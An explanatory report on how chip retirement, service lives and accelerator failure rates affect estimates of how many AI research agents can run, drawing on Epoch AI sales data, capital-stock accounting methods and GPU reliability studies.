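# Chip retirement and replacement in estimates of the number of AI researchers

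## From yearly chip output to a stock of AI researchers

AI research labour is research done by AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. An "AI researcher" here is a running AI system, not a person who studies AI. One way to estimate how much of this labour exists is to count the chips and estimate how many AI researchers each can run. The count rises as manufacturers deliver new chips each year and falls as owners retire old ones, some because they fail and others because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The typical lifespan of a chip is disputed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts it at between three and six years.

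### What a chip does when it runs an AI researcher

These chips are accelerators, processors that perform huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, about half of them from Nvidia.

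A language model is a very large set of numbers stored in the accelerator's memory. The accelerator uses these numbers to calculate each token (a word or part of a word) that the model outputs. To turn the model into a researcher, developers run it in a loop as an agent. The model outputs a command, for example to edit a file or start a test. A computer executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then outputs the next command.

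These loops can be long. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built a hardware test from records of coding agents that had resolved issues in public code repositories. In its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), sessions run for up to 200 turns, and the average request has about 27,000 input tokens, most of them tool results and accumulated history. The output at each turn is usually short. The chip keeps its intermediate results from the history in memory (the KV cache), so it only has to process the new tokens at each turn.

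One accelerator, or a group of accelerators that together hold a large model, serves many agents at once. Adding agents raises total output but slows each agent down. Artificial Analysis therefore set a minimum speed per agent, at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and searched for the largest number of agents the hardware could sustain at that speed. Even for one chip and one model, the number of researchers per chip depends on how fast each researcher has to work.

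A count of agents must also be converted into researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches the research output of one full-time human researcher. The conversion takes two steps, and most published estimates take only the first, which is to adjust for hours worked. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model and convert agents into full-time workers by hours alone. An agent runs 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent works the hours of about 4.2 employees. The second step is to compare what each produces in an hour. An agent that did a tenth as much research per hour as a human researcher would count as 0.42 researcher-equivalents, and one that did twice as much would count as 8.4. Li and Bye do not take this step, noting that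 agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes a level of productivity in its opening illustration, which supposes a hundred million systems "each as productive as a typical American worker" and compares them with the 135 million full-time workers in the United States.

### Flow and stock

Chip output is a flow, measured per year, while the number of chips in service is a stock, measured at a given moment. An accelerator delivered in 2024 can still run AI researchers in 2026, so the number of AI researchers running in 2026 depends on several years of chip output, minus the chips that owners have since retired.

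In words, this year's stock equals last year's stock, minus retirements during the year, plus new chips. In symbols:

S(t) = S(t − 1) − R(t) + N(t)

Here S(t) is the installed stock at the end of year t, R(t) is what owners retired during the year, and N(t) is what they installed. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the reasons for retirement, and the only difficulty is finding R.

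The terms need a common unit because a new chip may do many times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

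The number of AI researchers follows by multiplication:

L(t) = S(t) × q(t) × a(t)

L is the number of researcher-equivalents, q is the number that one H100e can run, and a is the share of the stock that its owners give to research. In an example with illustrative round numbers, a stock of 10 million H100e loses 1 million to retirement in a year and gains 20 million in new chips, which leaves 29 million. If each H100e can run half a researcher-equivalent and owners give 4% of the stock to research, L is 580,000. Without retirements, the stock would have grown threefold instead of 2.9-fold, and L would be 600,000. If owners had retired 5 million, the stock would have grown 2.5-fold.

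Those proportions are fairly close to recent experience. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and that the capacity newly installed that year was 2.7 times the 2024 figure. Tripling the stock in a year requires installing at least twice the starting amount, so at least two-thirds of the capacity in service at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that newly installed capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

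Some estimates leave out R because growth is this fast. Epoch AI adds up chip sales without deducting retirements, reasoning that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. This is a reasonable shortcut for a database of recent sales, but it is based on the growth rate rather than any measurement of how long chips last, so it becomes less reliable if growth slows.

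Sales figures also slightly overstate N. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, but some of these wait before anyone switches them on. Until then, they run no AI researchers and their service life has not begun.

Both q and a change over time. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of the organisation's findings, reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the number of agents per H100e must have risen. Part of the reason is that running agents depends heavily on memory, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection that accompanied a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world stock would grow from 10 million to 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. To account for memory, it estimated the capacity for research agents from memory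 bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory.

The research share a is harder to estimate. Companies use accelerators to serve customers and train models as well as to run AI researchers, and most of the world's stock is outside the leading AI companies. Those companies' share of the stock is probably rising, since Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. The formula also assumes that the chips used for AI researchers have the same mix of old and new as the whole stock. If a company ran its AI researchers only on its newest chips, retiring old chips would not directly remove any researchers, although the company might have to move some of the old chips' work onto the new ones.

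### Three meanings of depreciation

Most public discussion of how long accelerators last uses the word "depreciation", which has three easily confused meanings: a schedule in a company's accounts, a fall in market value, or a loss of working capacity. Only the loss of working capacity belongs in R.

If a company bought an H100 at its 2022 release price ($34,000, according to Epoch AI) and put it into service that autumn, the chip would be four years old by the autumn of 2026.

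In its accounts, the company spreads the cost of the chip over an accounting useful life. Large cloud companies generally do this in equal yearly amounts, which is called the straight-line method. On a six-year schedule with no value left at the end, the company has written off two-thirds of the price after four years, and the chip's book value is about $11,300. On a four-year schedule, the same chip's book value is zero by then. As National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains, under American accounting rules each company estimates how long it expects to use its own assets, so two companies with similar hardware can arrive at different figures and both comply. The straight-line method is a convention, and the rules also permit faster write-offs in the early years.

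Market value follows a different path because buyers set it. National Law Review, drawing on press reports, notes that some H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Rents also fell, from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, or 57%, according to figures from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data center GPU prices*. But market value does not have to decline steadily. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how H100 rents recovered as customers booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Before late 2025, most observers had expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that a separate index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in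 mid-October 2026, 4.6% higher than a month before.

A chip's book value is also only loosely related to what it can earn in the rental market. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented around the clock would bring in about $24,000 a year, before accounting for idle time and the costs of electricity and the surrounding server. That is more than twice the chip's $11,300 book value under the six-year schedule.

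Working capacity is simpler, because the four-year-old H100 still performs as many operations per second as when it was installed, unless it has developed a fault. The release of Blackwell doesn't change that. The chip counts as one H100e until it fails or its owner switches it off, and as zero after that. It may even run more agents than it used to, because engineers keep improving the software. For example, Artificial Analysis observed almost daily improvements in the configurations for serving DeepSeek V4 Pro in the period after the model's release.

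Confusing these meanings can produce large errors. Suppose a million H100s from 2022 are all still running. The correct figure is then a million H100e, but an estimate would count only 333,000 if it applied the six-year accounting schedule, or about 430,000 if it applied the 57% fall in rents. The same confusion can also make an estimate too high, since a company may still list chips at a positive value in its accounts while planning to unplug them next year.

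Market value can still affect the count, because a fall in a chip's value can lead its owner to retire it. An owner has a reason to switch off a chip that no longer earns enough to pay for its electricity, or whose place in the data centre is needed for something better. But the owner may not decide to do so until years after the price has fallen, and in the meantime chips are often moved to other work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and such chips remain in wide use afterwards. A chip moved from training new models to running agents is still part of the stock, and the move may well increase the number of AI researchers.

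### Why the growth rate matters

In many economists' models of growth, ideas get harder to find, so each percentage improvement takes more research than the one before. Steady progress therefore needs a research effort that keeps growing. A forecast of AI progress based on such a model depends on how fast L grows as well as how large it is.

Chip retirements take capacity out of the stock in any given year, and they may also change how quickly the stock grows. How much do they change the number of AI researchers and its growth rate?

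## Adding up yearly output: the stock equation under different service lives

National statisticians face the same task with machinery, vehicles and buildings, which they can rarely count directly. They mostly estimate these capital stocks with the perpetual inventory method, which adds up past investment and deducts whatever has since gone out of service. *Measuring Capital* (2009), the OECD's manual for statistical offices, describes this as by far the most common approach.

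For accelerators, the calculation runs cohort by cohort, a cohort being all the chips delivered in the same year. Each cohort's capacity is multiplied by the fraction still in service, and the stock is the total:

S(t) = N(t) × s(0) + N(t − 1) × s(1) + N(t − 2) × s(2) + …

N is annual output, as before, and the survival fraction s(k) is the share of a cohort still running k years after delivery. It starts at or near one and can only fall. Retirements in any year, R(t), are the sum of each cohort's drop in s multiplied by its original size, so the identity S(t) = S(t − 1) − R(t) + N(t) still holds. Given annual output, the survival curve is enough to calculate R.

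The OECD illustrates the method with 16 years of investment, all in the prices of the final year. About 84% of the assets bought eight years before the final year are still in service, but only 0.6% of the oldest ones are. Investment totals 16,153 currency units and the surviving stock is 11,174, so 31% has been retired.

*Perpetual inventory method*, Dey-Chowdhury's article on practice at Britain's Office for National Statistics, lists the method's key parameters as the service life, the distribution of retirements and a depreciation function. Statisticians use the depreciation function to work out what the stock is worth. A count of AI researchers doesn't need that function and can use what statisticians call the gross capital stock, in which an old asset counts the same as a new one until it retires.

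The OECD warns that the gross stock is a good guide to productive capacity only when assets keep their full efficiency until they fail. Economists call this the "one-hoss shay" pattern, after a carriage in an Oliver Wendell Holmes poem that runs perfectly for a century and then collapses. The OECD's examples are structures such as warehouses and parking lots. Accelerators also fit the pattern well, since working chips do not slow down with age.

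### Constant loss and fixed life

Two simple survival patterns show how service life affects the stock. One is a constant loss rate, under which every chip has the same chance of retiring at every age. If the rate is δ, a fraction e^(−δa) of the cohort is left after *a* years, and the average life is 1/δ. An average life of six years means about 15% of the remaining chips retire each year, and an average of three years means about 28%. Random breakdowns would produce a pattern like this.

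Under a fixed service life L, every chip in a cohort retires at age L. This is closer to what happens when a company removes its old servers on a schedule.

Now suppose that output has been growing at a steady continuous rate g. If output today runs at a rate of I per year, then a years ago it ran at I × e^(−ga), and a fraction s(a) of those chips is still in service. The stock is the sum over all ages:

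S = I × ∫ e^(−ga) s(a) da

With a constant loss rate, the integral runs over all ages and gives

S = I / (g + δ)

With a fixed life, it stops at age L and gives

S = I × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g

If chips break down at random and owners also remove any still working at age L, the two formulas combine into I × (1 − e^(−(g+δ)L)) / (g + δ). The OECD manual uses a yearly version of the constant-loss formula to estimate a starting stock when investment records do not go back far enough.

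In each formula, the stock is output multiplied by a constant, so it grows at the same rate as output, g, whatever the service life. A shorter life makes the constant smaller, which lowers the stock by the same percentage at every date. The same is true of any other survival curve that doesn't change from one cohort to the next.

When chip output grows at a constant rate, the stock grows at the same rate whatever the service life. Suppose output multiplies by 2.5 each year and has just reached 100 units. With a three-year life, the stock is the last three years' output of 100, 40 and 16 units, or 156 in total. The next year adds 250 units and retires the 16, leaving 390, which is 2.5 times as many. If chips never retired, the stock would grow from 166.7 to 416.7 units, also 2.5 times. A shorter life means more retirements but also a smaller stock, so the new chips add proportionally more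 to it.

For a given starting stock, extra retirements slow growth in the year they occur. If owners who had always kept chips for six years switched to three, the stock would grow more slowly while they retired the older chips. Growth would then return to its old rate, but the stock would remain smaller than it would have been without the switch.

### Three years against six

With a six-year life, the stock contains six cohorts, and with a three-year life it contains the newest three. If output multiplies by G each year (so that G = e^g), each of the three older cohorts is smaller than the one delivered three years after it by a factor of G³. The older half of the stock is therefore G^(−3) times the size of the newer half, and doubling the life from three years to six multiplies the stock by

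1 + G^(−3)

The table gives the result for several growth rates, and also for constant loss rates with average lives of three and six years, where the factor is (g + 1/3) / (g + 1/6). The last column shows how long the stock with a fixed three-year life takes to reach the six-year stock's current size.

| Yearly growth in output (G) | Extra stock from a six-year life, fixed lives | Extra stock from a six-year average life, constant loss | Time for the three-year stock to catch up, fixed lives |
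|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6% | 15% | 25 days |
| 2.0 | 13% | 19% | 2 months |
| 1.5 | 30% | 29% | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 58% | 48% | 2.5 years |
| 1.0 (no growth) | 100% | 100% | never |

With chip output growing about 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, doubling the fixed service life of every accelerator would add only 6% to the number of AI researchers, less than a month's growth. This assumes old and new chips do research in proportion to their H100-equivalents. If output stopped growing, the same change would double the number.

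The effect is small when output grows quickly because little of the stock is old. The next table shows the age mix of a stock with no retirements and output growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Cohort | Share of stock | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| This year's | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Last year's | 24.0% | 84.0% |
| Two years before | 9.6% | 93.6% |
| Three years before | 3.8% | 97.4% |
| Four years before | 1.5% | 99.0% |
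| Five years before | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| All older cohorts | 0.4% | 100.0% |

The last two years' output makes up 84% of the total. A fixed three-year life removes everything from the fourth row down, which is 6.4% of the stock, and a six-year life removes only the last row.

The stock depends on the survival pattern as well as the average life. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, raising the average life from three years to six increases the stock by 6% when all chips retire at the same age, but by 15% when chips are lost at a constant rate. Constant loss removes chips of every age, including the newest ones, which make up most of the capacity. With an average life of three years, it makes the stock 27% smaller than it would be if no chips retired.

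Even a modest spread in retirement ages lowers the stock somewhat. Suppose that half of each cohort retires at two years and half at four, instead of all of it at three. The average life is the same, but the stock is now 9.3% below one that never retires, instead of 6.4% below. The gap is larger because the chips that retire a year early come from a much larger cohort than the ones that stay a year longer.

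The OECD prefers bell-shaped patterns, in which retirements build up to a peak around the average service life and then tail off. It considers a single retirement date implausible because some assets break early or have accidents, while others give good service for years beyond the average. It also considers it implausible that a steady share of a cohort retires every year from the first, because most assets are rarely discarded soon after installation.

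Much of the evidence on how asset retirements are spread over time is old. In the 1920s and 1930s, the engineer Robley Winfrey collected retirement records for 176 groups of industrial assets, from railway sleepers to waterworks boilers. In more than half of the groups, most retirements fell close together.

Statistics Netherlands has more recent figures from surveys of discarded assets, including computers. It fits a Weibull distribution to them, with a shape parameter α. At α = 1, the risk of retirement is the same at every age, and at very high values all the assets retire at almost the same age. The Dutch estimates of α for computers range from 1.14 to 2.84, so the risk rises with age but retirements are well spread out. At α = 2, where the risk rises in proportion to age, doubling the average life from three to six years adds about 11% to a stock whose output grows 2.5-fold a year. Office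 computers are a loose guide to accelerators in data centres, but 6% is probably a little low for the effect of this doubling. Measured failure rates for accelerators give some evidence of how much of the loss comes early.

The assumed service life matters far more for most kinds of capital than for accelerators. Statistics Canada re-estimated the country's manufacturing capital stock for 1950 to 1998 with different lives, and the OECD manual reports the results. Halving the lives lowered the stock by up to 50%, and lengthening them by half raised it by up to 40%. A 10% error in the lives moved the stock by 7% or 8%. For accelerators with a fixed life of about four years and output growing 2.5-fold a year, the same error moves the stock by about 1%.

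The result about growth rates did not hold in the Canadian test, where manufacturing investment did not grow at a steady rate and the stock mixed assets with different lives. Shorter lives generally raised the measured growth of the stock from 1950 to 1970 and lowered it from 1971 to 1998. As the OECD points out, service lives act like weights, so assigning a longer life to a fast-growing type of asset raises the growth of the whole stock. The same could happen with accelerators if, for example, the companies that expand fastest also keep their chips longest.

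### Epoch AI's chip sales data

The most detailed public series for N is Epoch AI's database of chip sales. Few companies publish the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers most of the figures. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's reported revenue from AI computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia has told investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For the H100 and the similar H200, it assumes a 2024 price between $25,000 and $32,000.

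Epoch AI's methods for other chip designers vary. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about revenue. It estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to modeled production costs. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a figure the company has disclosed for one chip generation, Trainium2. It uses analysts' estimates of volume for the Chinese company Huawei.

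One good check on the Nvidia figures is a statement by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The totals are close, but the Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, that gap would be about 1.2 million H100e.

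Epoch AI publishes the estimates by quarter and chip model. The yearly sums below come from a January 2026 version of that table, which was incomplete for the last quarter of 2025. The 2025 figure is therefore the total sold by the end of that year, about 20 million H100e according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), minus the sum for earlier years.

| Cohort | Output (million H100e) | Share of total at end of 2025 |
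|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 1% |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 6% |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 27% |
| 2025 | about 13.1 | 66% |

The early rows are somewhat too low because the table has no Google chips before the last quarter of 2022 and covers only Nvidia and Google until 2024, when it adds AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Those three account for about 25% of the capacity listed for the first quarter of 2024. Output from Nvidia and Google alone roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, but total output appears to quadruple because the table adds the other companies in 2024.

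Epoch AI estimates that growth in quarterly additions of capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, during the boom that followed ChatGPT, to about 2.5-fold a year since. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The absolute quantities are still rising quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than the table's total for 2022 and 2023 combined.

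Part of the increase comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips. Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates would make each year's capacity additions about 2.2 times the previous year's.

Epoch AI does not subtract retirements because output is growing fast and because many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. The yearly figures support this shortcut if chips have a fixed life. With a three-year life, only the 2022 cohort would have been retired by the end of 2025, or 1.4% of the total. The steady-growth formula gives 6% because it assumes output grows 2.5-fold a year, and growth was faster than that in the earlier years.

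Retirements matter more if chips go out of service at a constant rate from the day of delivery. With an average life of six years, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 14% below the sales total, and with an average of three years, 25% below it. A continuous loss rate of 5% a year would have left the stock about 5% below the total. So Epoch AI's claim that depreciation has a negligible effect holds only if few chips go out of service in their first two years.

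The difference between three-year and six-year lives will grow for a while even if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, because the rapid growth of 2023 will matter less and less. With fixed lives and the figures in the table, the stock under a six-year life would be 3% larger at the end of 2026, 5% larger at the end of 2027 and 6% larger at the end of 2028. The difference at the end of 2028 would consist of chips delivered from 2023 to 2025. These amount to almost 20 million H100e, nearly the whole world total at the end of 2025, compared with about 320 million H100e of newer chips. From 2026 through 2028, the stock would grow 2.57-fold a year with the longer life and 2.53-fold with the shorter one. The growth rates differ slightly because output has not been growing at a steady rate for long enough.

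Other errors in the count are larger. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, although errors for different chips may partly cancel out. Another error arises because the database counts chips from delivery rather than from first use.

In steady growth, a delay of d years between delivery and use multiplies the running stock by G^(−d). If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay cuts it by 20%, about three times as much as a fixed three-year service life does. Epoch AI gets a similar figure from the sales data. It estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running with a delay of one quarter, and about 12 million with a delay of two.

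The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. The full delay between sale and installation could be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chip, for instance when the buyer is a server manufacturer. Anyone using sales data to count AI researchers should correct for this delay before considering whether chips last three years or six.

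### Counting obsolescence only once

When the stock is measured in H100-equivalents, newer chips already count for more, so it is a mistake to also reduce the contribution of old chips because better ones have made them less valuable.

Suppose a company has a million H100s and a million B200s, a Blackwell model that counts as about 2.5 H100e. Its stock is 1 million plus 2.5 million, or 3.5 million H100e. Measured in B200s, with each H100 counting as 0.4, the same capacity is 1.4 million B200-equivalents. Mixing the two units, by counting each B200 as 2.5 and each H100 as 0.4, gives 2.9 million, which is 17% too low even though no chip has stopped working.

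Economists have had the same problem with ordinary computers. Statisticians convert spending on computers into constant-quality units, using price indices that adjust for improvements. An OECD manual explains that this scales down older machines relative to newer ones, even when the older machines work as well as ever. The manual quotes the economist Dale Jorgenson, who argued that once prices are adjusted this way, "no separate accounting for obsolescence is required". It also cites a study of resold personal computers by Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, which found that age had a negligible effect on their value after accounting for obsolescence.

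The error can become large when it compounds over a whole stock. Suppose an analyst marked down every chip by a factor of 1.3 for each year of age, to match the yearly gain in cost-effectiveness. This would act like an additional loss rate of 26% a year. If no chips were actually retired, the estimate would be 22% too low with output growing 2.5-fold a year, and 59% too low with output growing 1.2-fold.

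Counting chips without weights causes the opposite problem, because it ignores improvements in the chips. In the quarter when Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e, the number of TPUs rose by about 65% while their combined capacity doubled, as You reports. A count of chips would have missed much of that growth. Weights other than H100-equivalents may be better for estimating the number of AI researchers, but with those too, if a new chip's weight reflects its advantage over an old one, the old chip keeps its own weight for as long as it runs.

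Obsolescence can still reduce the stock by shortening service lives. The OECD gives the example of an energy-intensive machine that becomes uneconomic when energy prices rise. If owners switched off H100s for a similar reason, the survival fraction s for those cohorts would fall, which would lower the stock without any further mark-down.

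## How often accelerators physically fail

A cohort of chips shrinks as some break and owners switch off others that still work. Breakage is easier to measure, since large computing centres log hardware errors continuously and sometimes count the chips they replace. Published "failure rates" range from less than one event per 100 chips a year to more than a thousand, mostly because studies count different things. A study that counted permanent replacements among A100s and H100s found a loss of about 0.5% a year.

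### What breaks

That study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), covers Delta, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois with 448 A100s (from Nvidia's Ampere generation) and 608 H100s.

Many serious faults occur in memory. An error-correcting code automatically repairs a single flipped bit but cannot repair two flipped together. When two bits flip together, or when the same location keeps failing, the chip marks the faulty row and substitutes a spare at the next reset. Each A100 or H100 can do this up to 512 times. Delta's H100s had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years per chip, and its A100s about once every 32 years. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the H100's larger memory, 96 GB against 40 GB. In 92% of cases, the H100's recovery mechanisms limited the damage and the chip stayed usable.

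Connections can fail too. A chip heats and cools as its workload changes, which strains solder joints and connectors. A loose or cracked contact can make a GPU "fall off the bus", meaning its server can no longer reach it. This happened ten times to Delta's A100s in two and a half years. The links between GPUs produced 1,922 errors, but the hardware can resend lost data, and the centre's engineers considered most of these errors harmless. The A100s also lost contact 77 times with the unit that regulates voltage and clock speed, which nearly always crashed the running job.

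Another 3,857 errors came from a small auxiliary processor on the A100. The GPU must be reset to clear them, but bugs in the processor's built-in software can cause them, so a GPU that needs a reset may not be physically faulty.

### Interruptions, repairs and replacements

A fault can interrupt a job, require a reset or repair, or end the chip's service life. Of these faults, only those that end service life count toward R, the retirements term in the stock equation.

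Some interruptions need no work on the hardware. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, calls an interruption a "hardware-operable failure" if the job can resume on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. It cites records of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. Other faults take longer to clear. On Delta, a memory error in one H100 kept its server out of use for 19 hours before the server returned to service.

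The word "replace" can be misleading, because a server replaced during a training run can return after a repair. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how engineers kept four spare servers while training the open model K2 on 480 GPUs. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. When a server failed, the engineers replaced it with a spare and restarted the job from its last saved state.

Repairs can be common even if few chips are permanently lost. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If these failures were all permanent, 22–46% of the hardware would be lost each year. If each were instead repaired in a month, 2–5% of the hardware would be out of service at any time.

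When a vendor replaces a dead GPU for free under warranty, the owner has as many chips as before, and the vendor's sales revenue doesn't increase. An estimate that starts from revenue, as Epoch AI's does for Nvidia, may therefore miss both the failure and the replacement, and the two errors cancel out.

### The Llama 3 interruptions

The most quoted failure rate for accelerators, about 9% a year, comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory, which makes 220. (The paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but the correct share is 35%. The counts do add up to 419, so the error seems to be in the percentage.)

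The yearly rate follows from two steps:

220 / 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 / 54 = 9.1% a year

There were about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Including the paper's smaller categories of GPU fault, such as those in on-chip memory and the auxiliary processor, raises the figure to 11.

The 9% figure is not a replacement rate, because one GPU can cause several interruptions and many faults disappear after a reset. The job was also unusually sensitive because all 16,384 GPUs worked in step, so a brief fault in any one of them could stop the rest. Meta's categories also include both suspected and confirmed hardware problems.

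The interruption count alone cannot give the replacement rate. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly in only three of the interruptions, and software handled the others. More than three GPUs may have died, though, because software can drop a faulty server from the job and leave the repair for later. The replacement rate could also exceed 9%, because a GPU that fails a test before joining the job never interrupts it.

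More recent data from Meta show how much the interruption rate depends on how engineers run a cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs from all causes, compared with 17 for Llama 3. Faults in GPU computation and GPU memory account for about 3 of the 10.5, or 5 including all faults in devices on the server's internal connections. Faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause of interruptions and is now fourth, which the team credits to fixing specific faults and removing malfunctioning GPUs more quickly.

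The same team traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silently corrupted data to seven servers. Counting each interruption as a lost server would have overstated the loss at least fivefold. For jobs on about 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29 a year per 100 GPUs, which is almost three times the rate in the smaller job.

### Evidence from whole fleets

Delta is the most useful fleet for this purpose because the researchers report replacements as well as errors. They counted errors from system logs, merging repeated messages about the same fault. Over 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025, the A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and the centre replaced four GPUs because they would no longer start. Over 146 days, the H100s had 1,821 critical errors, and the centre replaced two because of memory faults.

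That makes six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years (one chip-year is one chip in service for one year), or 0.45% a year. With so few events, this rate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 1.0% for the two types combined, and for the H100s alone, the upper bound is 3%.

Most of the errors were not signs of a failing chip. Memory-management errors, which faulty user code can cause, made up 60% of the total on the A100s and 95% on the H100s. A few GPUs produced many of the errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, estimated that leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error would nearly triple the average time between errors.

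Delta's chips ran under fairly mild conditions, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and liquid cooling that kept their mean temperatures at or below 40°C. If failures rose in proportion to use, constant use would roughly double the replacement rate, to about 1% a year. The six replacements also exclude any made during testing before regular service, when errors were about ten times as frequent and engineers replaced some hardware. Once service began, the error rate had no clear upward or downward trend. This resembles the constant-loss pattern, but the replacement rate was far below the 15% a year implied by an average life of six years, or the 28% implied by three.

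Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had a much worse record. It had 18,688 GPUs and ran for nearly seven years, from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the laboratory had to rework the GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. The paper examines more than 100,000 chip-years using survival analysis, which combines the ages of failed units with those of units still running, and finds that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat.

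Titan's public records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). At least 11,000 of them were therefore added after the machine was full. If each replaced a GPU that was permanently removed, Titan replaced about 9% of its GPUs a year.

A true 9% loss is possible, but much of Titan's loss came from faults in particular hardware. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) splits the GPUs into an old and a new batch and finds many more failures in the old one. *SSH-Net* (2026) looks at each GPU's first failure in a cleaned set of 19,319 GPUs. It counts 3,093 uncorrectable memory errors and 1,127 cases of a GPU falling off the bus, so about 22% of the GPUs had one of these failures. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024)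 notes that both types can lead to replacement but don't always.

The readily available figure for Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, is a count of log entries. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes an analysis of 2020 data from 4,626 servers, each with six water-cooled V100s (an older Nvidia chip). The data included 250,000 records of GPU failures, or about nine per GPU. These records can't each represent a dead chip, because Oak Ridge would then have had to replace all of Summit's GPUs about nine times in a year.

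In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) report that the centre running the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses GPUs intensively (85–94% of the time) for five to six years, and then less intensively for several more. To spread manufacturing emissions over a realistic equipment life, they assume six years of intensive use and four of lighter use for the newest section, which has 1,456 H100s. The centre installed those H100s in 2024, so the five-to-six-year figure must come from experience with older GPUs. The figure does not show how many GPUs failed during that time.

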